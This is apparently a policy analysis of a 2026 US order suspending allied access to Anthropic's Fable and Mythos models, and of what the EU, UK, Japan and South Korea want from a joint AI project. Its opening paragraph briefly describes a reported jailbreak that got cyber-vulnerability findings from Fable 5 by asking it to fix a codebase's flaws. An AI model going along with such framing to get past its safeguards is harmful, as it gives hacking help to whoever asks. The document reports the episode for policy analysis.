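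Anthropic said that the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The company distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities and which no tester had yet found. It also argued that no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that companies would have to stop releasing new models if each one justified a recall.

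Most of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial. Anthropic had also contributed to the alarm. It had earlier described Mythos as too dangerous for a broad release, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. An official who believed that description had some reason to act quickly on news of even a small flaw in the safeguards.

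The choice of whom to cut off is much harder to defend, since an American criminal could have used the jailbreak just as well as a foreign one. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, offers the most likely explanation: export controls were the only tool the administration had. Export controls regulate who may receive a technology, by nationality and destination, so they are a poor way to fix a faulty safeguard. Officials who use them for that purpose will cut off foreigners whether or not foreigners are the problem.

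Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet the order made no exception for British nationals or for anyone else who had worked on the tests. It treated Britain, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, the same as Russia or Iran. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, pointed out that the same government wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from America's best models. GMF adds that security researchers need access to new models to find their weaknesses, so the order also shut out people who might have helped fix the problem.

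The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*. Fable became available again, but Mythos remained open only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had previously planned to extend to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the department kept the power to withdraw access again whenever it chose. It also reports that government concerns forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages in June, and calls the result an "ad-hoc licensing regime". Allies therefore regained access to Fable without learning what might lead the government to suspend it again.

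### How the European Union joined Pax Silica

The EU took months to sign the Pax Silica declaration, and did so while the suspension was still in force. On 27 March the member states failed to authorise the Commission to negotiate because France would have voted against, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. French diplomats denied that France was alone. They say in Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026) that seven other countries also wanted clarification and objected to an American refusal to negotiate.

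Three weeks later the EU was still divided. According to *EU splits on US-led initiative as new export control regime* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the main concern was a possible new American export-control regime for AI chips. France went further, calling the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* interprets this as an objection to the United States setting the terms for the technology Europe runs on, regardless of what happened with chips.

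Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join, partly so that Europe would deal with the United States as a bloc. Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed separately. Each signature made a common refusal less useful, because the United States could get much of what it wanted from individual governments. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join* reports that some governments asked for a firmer commitment to European unity because they feared the United States would try to divide them.

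The Commission assured the member states in writing that joining would not affect the EU's export controls, investment screening or freedom to regulate. It said it was joining on the understanding that a joint EU–US trade statement of August 2025 already guaranteed European access to advanced semiconductors, and it promised to ask Washington to confirm this. The statement also envisages Europe buying at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips, and the Commission evidently expected that such a large customer could rely on delivery.

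It did not get the confirmation. According to Reiners, France dropped its objections after receiving an informal assurance that members would not have to copy American export controls on chip technology, such as ASML's machines. Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official travelled to the United States on 23 June to sign. Reiners identifies the official as Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital policy official, and says Viola's most important request was a guarantee of access to chips and AI models. Viola returned to Brussels without even an informal guarantee, when the suspension was in its second week.

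The EU thus received an assurance about what Pax Silica would not require of it, but none about what it would receive. Even that assurance may offer little protection, because it covers only Pax Silica. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would separately press the Netherlands to follow American rules on ASML, and an informal assurance from the administration could hardly stop Congress from passing it.

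The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) lists the EU's reasons for signing as more secure supply chains, better coordination with partners and new opportunities for European business. According to The Next Web, Europe makes too few advanced chips to manage alone and hoped to influence the rules from inside. Signing also committed the EU to little, since the text binds nobody, but for the same reason it was never going to bring much in return. Holding out for a guarantee might have delayed the signing without producing one.

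In early July a European delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told reporters that the EU hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about getting Mythos through Project Glasswing. The EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber at the time. Regnier added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". The EU was applying to a company whose decisions the US government could override, though Glasswing may well give European defenders what they need.

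### Was the June order coercion?

Europeans often call the American power to cut off a service a "kill switch". Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis in October 2026, thinks the June order made them fear it more than they should. Reiners describes the order as a "kneejerk response" to a reported jailbreak, and argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it would have less self-destructive ways to do it than telling some of America's most valuable companies to stop serving their customers.

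The order leaves allies with the worry that they can lose access as a side effect of American domestic policy. It doesn't seem to have been meant to pressure them, since it made no demand of any ally, and a government trying to extract something from Europe would hardly have shut down American users as well.

Kahn reports in *Fortune* that, before the June order, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". Some observers therefore saw the order as further punishment. Ball could not tell whether the government was using the law against Anthropic in particular or taking an extreme view of national security.

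The evidence for punishment is circumstantial, and the staged release of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. Which explanation is correct matters little to an ally. A bank in Frankfurt lost the models either way, in a dispute that had nothing to do with Germany. Losing access by accident is in some respects worse than being coerced, because the ally's government has no demand to meet and nobody to deter. Reiners's description of a hasty order supports the worry about accidental cutoffs at least as much as it eases the worry about deliberate ones.

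The argument that such an order is self-destructive may also weaken with time. The order harmed the United States largely because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig has since told AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. If developers install such checks, a future order could exclude foreigners without cutting off Americans. The companies would still lose foreign revenue, but most of the domestic damage that now discourages such an order would disappear.

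Reiners proposes that Washington guarantee access. If the administration does not intend to use access as a weapon, it should lose little by making such a promise, which would also make American technology easier to sell. The administration has refused, and Reiners thinks it wants allies to stay loyal to American technology while it keeps the right to exploit its dominance when convenient. GPPi describes departments that cannot agree on a policy, which would also explain the refusal. A more defensible reason is that no president would want to promise never to suspend a model that turned out to be dangerous.

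A narrower promise would avoid that last difficulty. Washington could agree to give allies notice except in an emergency, publish its reasons afterwards, and exempt hospitals or allied cyber defenders. Anthropic asked for something similar for itself. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair process, set in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would help the allies even if they had no formal part in it, because they could see what kinds of problem led to a suspension. To prevent a suspension, they would need a say in the decision, which is much more than they asked for in June.

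### The case against digital sovereignty

Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, gives the administration's fullest reply to its critics in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He argues mainly against the United Nations, which has encouraged every country to have at least some computers, data and models of its own, but his argument applies equally to Europe.

Helberg starts from the idea, popular in Silicon Valley, that a company copying an existing product enters a crowded market and sees its profits disappear, while one that invents something new has the market to itself. If forty governments each paid for a national AI model, they would all be building the same thing for markets too small to support it, and the leading companies would have moved on by the time they finished. Helberg calls this result "synchronized mediocrity" and argues that countries should instead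 buy the best technology from trusted partners and put their effort into building on it.

The main example is 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. No American company made the central equipment, and the United States did not spend heavily to create one. American companies bought the equipment from allies and concentrated on cloud services, software and AI. Helberg presents Pax Silica as the same policy on a larger scale, with one partner supplying computing, another minerals, and others talent or capital.

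The economic part of this argument is persuasive. Forty countries that each spent a small fraction of a frontier developer's budget would probably get forty mediocre models. The example of 5G is less helpful. A telephone company keeps the radio mast it buys, and the foreign manufacturer can't normally take it back, whereas a customer who uses a model over the internet loses it when the developer closes the connection. The United States also cared which countries 5G suppliers came from and, as GPPi recalls, pressed other countries to avoid Chinese equipment through its Clean Network Initiative.

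Helberg also judges sovereignty almost entirely by whether it makes money. A government may want its own model for the same reason it keeps an oil reserve. A model a year behind would sell badly, but it could keep a tax office or a hospital working during an 18-day suspension. Reiners complains that Helberg never addresses why Europeans want technological independence. GPPi more fairly describes a choice between supporting Europe's own suppliers and accepting weaker technology for now, or buying the best and accepting that the seller can put pressure on Europe.

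Parts of the essay would worry an ally more than reassure it. Helberg predicts that American firms will "stand alone at the frontier" and keep the largest profits and the "commanding heights of the global economy". President Trump similarly told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europeans were losing their way as entrepreneurs. If American firms do stand alone over the next decade, allies will have even less to bargain with than they have now.

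However, Helberg objects to forty separate copies, and his objection has little force against a single programme that several countries pay for together. His phrase for Pax Silica, a "coalition of capabilities", would fairly describe a joint AI project. But Pax Silica applies the idea to minerals, factories and cargo, and leaves the development of frontier models to American companies.

### "Trusted partners" since the summer

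At the G7 summit in Evian in June, while the two Anthropic models were still switched off, the United States and Europe discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to frontier models. The phrase was already in the Pax Silica declaration, but the June order had shown how little it meant in practice. Governments outside Europe were also interested. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that they applied similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them. He was asking for more than Viola had, because he wanted a part in making the rules as well as access to the models.

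By October, according to Reiners, American controls on frontier models had only become tighter. One reason may be that a scheme to exempt allies is harder to design than it sounds. Washington would have to decide whether to trust countries, organisations or individual people. Exempting British citizens from the June order would not have helped them, because Anthropic could not identify them. A country-based scheme would need nationality checks, which would also make it easier to cut foreigners off. Allies would be better protected against losing access by accident, but somewhat more exposed to a president who wanted to put pressure on one of them. Approving organisations, as Project Glasswing does, avoids most of the checking, but it reaches a few hundred institutions at most and leaves ordinary businesses unprotected.

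Some companies and governments have begun to plan for partial access. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI developer Cohere told Axios that such companies and governments would join Pax Silica, use American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

The latest American initiative does not directly address access to AI. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The EU, Canada, Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands did not sign. They may have been absent because the State Department held the signing at a retreat for founders, and the group consists of the original seven signatories and three other early members. Only five of the nine states on MacAskill's list of founders took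 part.

The ten governments plan working groups on innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of technology. According to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) describes its guiding idea as "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which members protect their technology together and rely less on outside suppliers. A central aim is to stop sensitive knowledge from leaking. Bureaucracy Times notes that the governments have not settled how they will carry out any of their commitments, so an ally could still use the working groups to ask for notice before the next suspension, or for an exemption from it. But the groups' stated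 subjects mostly concern keeping technology from outsiders, and in June the United States treated all its allies as outsiders.

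## What do the EU and the UK want?

The EU and the UK both want to use American AI without the risk of suddenly losing access to it, but their approaches are nearly opposite. The EU relies on its laws and its large market, and plans to build more computing capacity of its own. The UK has tried to make itself useful to the US government, mainly by testing American models before their release.

### The EU's plans for its own computing

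In April 2025 the European Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which proposed up to five "AI gigafactories". Each would be a data centre with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as each of the AI computing sites the EU was then setting up. A €20 billion fund would help attract private investors. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states, though an expression of interest requires little commitment. In January 2026 the member states were still changing the rules of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, so that it could support the gigafactories.

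A site with 100,000 chips could train a capable model. But at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, €20 billion would buy a little over half a gigawatt in total across all the sites. Belfield expected a single frontier training run to need five gigawatts by 2030. Most of the chips would probably be Nvidia's, so an American export rule could block further deliveries.

The EU seems likely to miss a similar target for chips. The Chips Act of 2023 aimed to give the EU 20% of the world chip market by 2030. In April 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, called this very unlikely and cited the European Commission's forecast of 11.7%.

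In early June 2026, shortly before the Anthropic suspension, the Commission announced a technology sovereignty package with plans to boost European AI (Newsday 2026). In 2025 it had said it wanted to at least triple Europe's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, partly through a new Cloud and AI Development Act. The world's AI computing capacity has been more than tripling every year. Data-centre capacity is a different measure, since newer chips do more computing in the same building, but Europe could meet its target and still end up with a smaller share of the world's AI computing than it has now.

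Chatham House concludes in its February paper on middle powers that the EU will not become a frontier AI leader, though it can gain some autonomy and bargaining power by pooling resources. The gigafactories make most sense as insurance against another cut-off, and they would slightly improve Europe's alternatives to a joint project.

### Would the AI Act bind the project's models?

A Commission spokesperson discussing a technology dialogue with Washington told Axios and other reporters in July that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". The same position would matter much more in a joint project because of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

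The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, so it would cover a model that the project trained in Texas and sold in Munich. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it would largely not apply to a model that the project was still developing and testing, even in Rotterdam. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A joint project could do a lot under these exemptions, but they would not cover selling its models to European businesses.

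The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. The provider must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the Act's figure. Any model worth building jointly would far exceed the EU's threshold.

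A careful project would want to do most of these things anyway, so the harder problem is who decides whether it has done them well enough. The Act lets the Commission demand information, fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Under MacAskill's plan, members would vote on when to deploy a model. The United States could win that vote with allied support, and the Commission could still keep the model out of the EU market, even if the EU had no seat in the project.

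A treaty could resolve the conflict, for instance by letting the project's own safety tests count as compliance with the AI Act. Treaties that the EU concludes bind its institutions and take precedence over ordinary EU laws. Germany and the Netherlands could not arrange this by themselves. They would remain bound by the AI Act whatever they signed with the United States, and generally only the EU may conclude a treaty that would affect common EU rules.

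The Commission is probably more flexible than it sounds. In November 2025, after France and Germany had both called for a delay, it proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as AI for hiring or credit scoring, by up to 16 months. So the EU will soften its own law when European companies complain, but it seems much less willing to do so because an American president has asked. An American-led project that wanted easier terms would therefore do better to present them as mutual recognition of tests than as an exemption.

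### France, Germany and the Netherlands

France puts the most weight on autonomy. It has Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose models, plenty of nuclear electricity and its own nuclear weapons, so it depends on the United States less than Germany does. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron called the American order "strictly nationalist" but welcomed officials' recognition of the dangers of frontier models. According to Newsday, he forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, proposed starting with cooperation between security agencies, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down.

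France's position is coherent, though its partners might reasonably suspect that it wants the insurance as much as the partnership. Mistral needs customers outside France, and each American cut-off makes them easier to find. Britain News' *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026) lists Germany and the Netherlands among the countries that joined Pax Silica in June, alongside the EU. France is not on the list and takes part only through the EU's signature.

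German companies make parts for ASML's most advanced machines, with Zeiss supplying the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers, but Germany has no developer of general-purpose models as prominent as Mistral. Its large industrial companies want good AI soon, and some, including SAP and Siemens, hope to sell their own products alongside American models. The German government would therefore probably care less about who trains a model than about whether German factories could count on using it.

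Dutch interests centre on ASML, and the government's main quarrel with Washington is over who gets to decide what the company sells to China. ASML would benefit from more AI data centres almost anywhere, since a gigafactory in Spain and a joint project in Texas would both need chips made on its machines. But in September 2025 it also invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, the French alternative to American AI companies, and became its largest shareholder. It did so even though the Netherlands is usually counted among the European countries that lean more towards the United States.

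Brookings treats France's early opposition to Pax Silica as a sign of European fragmentation. France, Germany and the Netherlands do want different things from the United States, but their demands are fairly easy to combine. One agreement could give France a European supplier, Germany guaranteed access, and the Netherlands control of its own export licences. It would be harder to get them to hold out for one another's demands once Washington had met their own.

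### Who would hold the European seat?

MacAskill's plan gives founding seats to Germany and the Netherlands. The draft treaty on Forethought's website invites the EU, alongside China, to join as an ordinary member. It does not name France, which could apply like any other country. Ordinary members could buy shares and vote, but they would not have access to the shutdown switches or hold any part of the encrypted model weights.

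France is neither a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance nor essential to the chip supply chain, so it does not meet MacAskill's tests for a founder. But choosing founders by these tests leaves out much of Europe's power. The EU sets trade policy for its members, so Germany and the Netherlands could not threaten to close the European market to American AI. The EU could, but it would not be a founder.

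If Germany and the Netherlands signed alone, the talks would move quickly, but France would have strong reason to obstruct the project in Brussels, and the conflict with the AI Act would remain. Alternatively, the EU could take one seat for all its members, as Euratom, its nuclear counterpart, does in ITER, the international fusion reactor in southern France. Fusion research can tolerate slow decisions, but 27 governments might take too long to agree to pause a dangerous training run. They took months to agree even on joining Pax Silica. Many governments would also hesitate to share secrets with 26 others, and the EU treaties leave national security to each state.

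The most workable arrangement may be to add France as a tenth founder and have the EU sign a separate agreement on market access and the AI Act. The United States would dislike having a third EU country among the founders. In return, it would get a single answer on whether it could sell the project's models in Europe, which neither Germany nor the Netherlands could give it.

### What Britain offers Washington

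Britain is among the founders largely because of its intelligence ties with the United States. The two countries have formally shared intercepted communications since 1946, and MacAskill chose the Five Eyes partly because they already have arrangements for handling one another's secrets, which a joint project would need from its first day.

The relationship between the UK and the US now includes military AI. *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in July 2026, was preparing to announce a defence AI deal on his way to meeting President Trump in New York on 22 September. *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (Business Quarter, 2026) says the deal brings together a Ministry of Defence taskforce and the Pentagon's digital and AI office to work on systems that the two countries' forces can use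 together.

Britain's most distinctive asset is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since 2023. Several other countries' institutes, including the American one, use its testing software. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) write in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that AISI was the only organisation outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They argue that Britain's AI companies and institutions give it something to offer the United States and China in return for their technology.

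AISI's weakness as a bargaining asset became obvious two days after Burnham met Trump. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An official said this was partly "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and withheld it from the institute.

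The administration withdrew the request in October, and American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The interruption lasted 17 days, about as long as the June suspension.

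A British minister apparently changed American policy in under three weeks, which Brussels has not managed, and the episode could be grounds for optimism. But AISI has no legal power to demand models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and depends on the developers' goodwill. The Americans would lose some skilled and friendly scrutiny if Britain stopped testing for them, but AISI would lose the main models it tests if they stopped supplying them. Britain can therefore hardly threaten to withdraw its testing, which needs American permission, though it can make the testing good enough that American officials would miss it.

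Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access. They suggest that it set standards for private testing companies and do research on verification, meaning ways to check whether a developer or country is keeping an AI agreement. They think it could be a neutral intermediary because it belongs to neither superpower. A joint project would need someone to check that the host country was following the rules, and its smaller members would probably trust British inspectors more than American ones.

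### The technology deal with the United States

The Tech Prosperity Deal of September 2025 is the closest thing Britain has to a bilateral agreement on AI. It is a memorandum of understanding that covers AI, civil nuclear power and quantum technology, and provides for a ministerial working group and annual meetings, according to techUK's *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025). The two governments planned to have their AI testing bodies work together and to build joint AI models for biotechnology and fusion energy, according to MLex's *US, UK sign sweeping new tech deal on AI, quantum* (2025). These models most resemble a joint AI project, though they would be specialised tools rather than frontier systems.

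Washington suspended the deal in December 2025 because it was unhappy with the progress of wider trade talks. Negotiations restarted in February 2026, but by late October the two sides were still stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). The tax takes 2% of the British revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces, most of which are American.

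Trump has threatened 100% tariffs over digital services taxes. In August, after the administration insisted that the threat was "not a bluff", Britain signalled that it might reconsider its tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). Before Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats were already assuring American officials that he would not target American technology firms (PoliticsHome, *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy*, 2026).

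American companies had announced £31 billion of British investment alongside the deal, and some of it now looks uncertain. Microsoft has reportedly ended its contract for a supercomputer in Loughton, Essex, unveiled during Trump's 2025 visit, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). The reported reason was delays in connecting it to the British grid, which Washington did not cause. Cavanaugh and Singer note that some British data centres face a 15-year wait for a connection and that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in the United States. Britain would struggle to argue that a joint project should put a large share of its computers in Britain.

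The deal also shows how Washington tends to bargain with Britain. The US government made cooperation on AI depend on a tax and on online safety rules that have almost nothing to do with AI. A British government negotiating a joint project alone should expect Washington to tie the project's terms to whatever else the two countries are arguing about at the time.

### Sovereign AI and the agreement with Norway

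Britain's Sovereign AI Unit works like a venture capital firm, according to Bennett School (2026). In 2025, the government promised it up to £500 million, which Anthropic would now spend on computing and infrastructure in about a week. The unit can't build a national frontier model on that budget and does not appear to be trying to. It invests in promising specialised businesses that might become hard for others to do without.

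The British state has bought a small stake in Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to discover drugs. Google's American parent company, Alphabet, controls Isomorphic. The investment may still be good industrial policy, because the scientists and laboratories are in Britain. But a minority stake would not let Britain keep the company's technology in the country if Alphabet wanted to move it. Chatham House describes Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 as "a major strategic loss" for the UK and recommends that governments review foreign takeovers of important AI companies.

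On 12 November 2026 Britain signed a statement of intent with Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible cooperation on hosting national computing and public services, defence AI, new chips and model testing. Norway has plenty of clean electricity, which Britain lacks, while Britain has experienced model testers and several chip start-ups. The statement creates no legal obligations and has no budget. Norwegian data centres could eventually let Britain run models outside American jurisdiction, though they would still need American chips.

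### Would Britain do better with Washington or with Europe?

British ministers have been keeping both options open. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to work on AI security with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In June the business secretary, Peter Kyle, proposed a technology partnership with the EU modelled on the American deal (Martuscelli, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, 2026). In October the Burnham government renewed an AI security partnership with Canada that includes coordinated tests and exchanges of information and possibly of staff (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

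Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, but Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that this needs the support of the United States and China.

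Bargaining together does not always help. In *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (1988), the economists Henrik Horn and Asher Wolinsky showed that two groups of workers gain from forming one union if their employer can easily replace one group with the other. If the employer needs both groups to produce anything, the workers do better in separate unions, because each group can stop production by itself.

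The same reasoning applies to allies. In the invented figures below, the UK and the EU each decide whether to join an American project. In separate talks, each gets half of the value it adds to a project the other has already joined. In joint talks, they get half of the value they jointly add and split it equally.

| What Britain and the EU offer | Either one alone adds | Both together add | Each gets in separate talks | Each gets in joint talks |
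|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much the same thing | 10 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Things that only work together | 2 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Political approval belongs mostly in the first row. A project that included either Britain or the EU would already look much less like an American monopoly, so the second to join would add less and could ask for less. The same is true of safety testers. Intelligence ties and lithography machines fit neither row well, because each is useful to Washington whether or not it has the other. Britain and the Netherlands would therefore lose little by negotiating over them separately.

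Britain would therefore probably do best to keep working bilaterally with the United States on intelligence and model testing, where it has got results, and to negotiate alongside other European countries over votes, notice before a cut-off and the right to object. Under MacAskill's rule that two thirds of the founders must agree to a major decision, Britain could not block one alone. If France became the tenth founder, Britain, France, Germany and the Netherlands could block one together.

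MacAskill wants the allies to form a coalition before approaching Washington, because this would strengthen their position. Britain would be the easiest member to lure away. It has more to lose from American displeasure than France does, and the White House could offer it early access to models while giving up almost nothing. European governments know this, and may not trust Britain with their negotiating position until it has turned down such an offer.

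### What each would probably accept

No government has published a negotiating position on a joint project, so the table contains inferences from what the EU and the UK have said and done in 2025 and 2026.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Would insist on | Guaranteed supply of chips and models; a role for France or for the EU itself | Early access for AISI; notice before any cut-off |
| Would trade away | Large purchases of American chips; some delay or simplification of AI rules | The digital services tax; most claims to host the computers |
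| Would refuse | A formal exemption from the AI Act; American authority over ASML's exports | Terms that put intelligence sharing at risk |

The EU's demand for guaranteed supply is the least certain entry. The EU signed Pax Silica without any such guarantee, but joining required almost nothing of it. A joint project would require billions of euros and a promise not to train rival models. Mistral's supporters in Paris would be unlikely to accept that promise in exchange for access that Washington could withdraw. Britain has no comparable company to give up, so it would probably settle for weaker guarantees than France and sign sooner.

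## What do Japan, South Korea and Taiwan want?

Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would probably accept terms that France would refuse. American AI depends on their chips, memory and factory equipment, but they depend on the United States to deter attacks, mainly by China on Japan and Taiwan and by North Korea on South Korea. Above all, each wants the United States to keep having reasons to defend it, and a joint project would appeal to them partly because it would add another.

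The United States has defence treaties with Japan and South Korea and keeps roughly 54,000 troops in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea. Neither country has another treaty ally. Washington ended its treaty with Taiwan after recognising the government in Beijing in 1979, and American law provides for selling Taiwan defensive weapons but doesn't commit the United States to defend it. None of the three has nuclear weapons. A South Korean government that quarrelled with Washington would have no other ally to turn to, while a European one would still have about thirty NATO allies, including nuclear-armed Britain and France.

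Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have already bargained with the Trump administration over large sums of money and who controls them. In 2025 and 2026 each promised investment in American industry in return for lower tariffs. The EU got the same 15% ceiling on most goods, but it only said that it expected its companies to invest $600 billion, while Tokyo and Seoul agreed to pay for projects that the American president picks. Military dependence explains only part of this difference, because Brussels can't direct European companies' money and had a larger market to bargain with. Washington's open threat was about trade, and *From Reciprocal Tariffs to Economic Security*, a Japanese essay from December 2025, notes that Washington accepted the 15% ceiling without demanding a bigger Japanese defence budget.

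### Japan's $550 billion

The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the governments of Japan and the United States, signed on 4 September 2025, sets the terms for Japanese investment in the United States. The US president selects projects recommended by an investment committee, which the US commerce secretary chairs. A second committee, with members from both countries, can raise strategic and legal concerns but has no vote. Once the president selects a project, Japan has at least 45 business days to send the money. A separate company, run by the United States or someone it chooses, holds each investment. New investments can continue until 19 January 2029, President Trump's last full day in office.

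Under the appendix, the Japanese and US governments share the cash equally until each has received a set amount, and the United States takes 90% of the rest. The set amount is interest on what Japan has not yet recovered, plus one instalment of the principal, which is spread over up to 20 years. This appears to apply period by period, so the United States could start taking 90% of the surplus in a good year long before Japan had recovered its investment. The profit split is usually summarised more simply, as half each until Japan has its money back and then 90% for the United States.

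Suppose Japan pays for a $10 billion plant with a 20-year life, at an illustrative interest rate of 5%. In the first year it would be due $1 billion, half of it interest and half principal. If the plant had $3 billion to distribute, the United States and Japan would each get $1 billion, and the remaining $1 billion would be split, with $900 million going to the United States and $100 million to Japan. If the plant had only $1.5 billion, each would get $750 million, and Japan would have to wait for the other $250 million it was due.

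Japan splits a plant's earnings equally with the United States as they come in, whereas an ordinary lender is paid before the owner takes any profit. A plant therefore has to earn twice the payments due to Japan to make them in full and on time. The United States puts up none of the capital, though it intends to help with land, permits, electricity and customers.

Japan may decline to fund a project after consulting the United States. It would then lose the interest part of the payments it receives until the United States had collected an extra sum equal to what Japan had withheld. The president could also impose any tariff he chose on Japanese goods. The memorandum is not legally binding and either side can end it by written notice, but in practice Japan's ability to refuse depends on how willing it is to risk its car exports.

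The Japanese essay describes the arrangement more favorably, as an "envelope" of loans and guarantees from state lenders. The main lender, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, is legally required to ensure that it gets its money back, which gives it a reason to press for sound projects. The essay also reports that some insiders think the state lenders are taking on the risk of losses to secure the lower tariff for Japanese exporters. That may be a reasonable trade for Japan as a whole, but it does not give Japan control.

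### South Korea's $350 billion

South Korea signed its own memorandum in November 2025, after seeing Japan's, and got somewhat better terms. Only $200 billion is cash structured like Japan's investment. The other $150 billion is for shipbuilding and can include private investment and guarantees. The industry minister said the shipbuilding portion would not be subject to profit-sharing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* (2025).

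The most valuable improvement is a yearly limit. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) says that South Korea need not provide more than $20 billion in any calendar year, and may ask to change the amount or timing if the payments threaten its currency. At that rate, paying the cash portion would take at least ten years. Seoul had good reason to worry about its currency, since the full $350 billion equals about four fifths of its foreign reserves.

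The other terms are close to Japan's. The US president selects the projects, the United States owns the project companies and takes 90% of the proceeds after repayment, and South Korea risks tariffs if it refuses a project. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026), the projects must be commercially reasonable, and the United States should, where feasible, appoint project managers whom South Korea suggests. The institute, which is registered in Washington as an agent of a South Korean public body, warns of moral hazard because the United States gains most from risky projects with high returns, while South Korea bears the losses if they fail.

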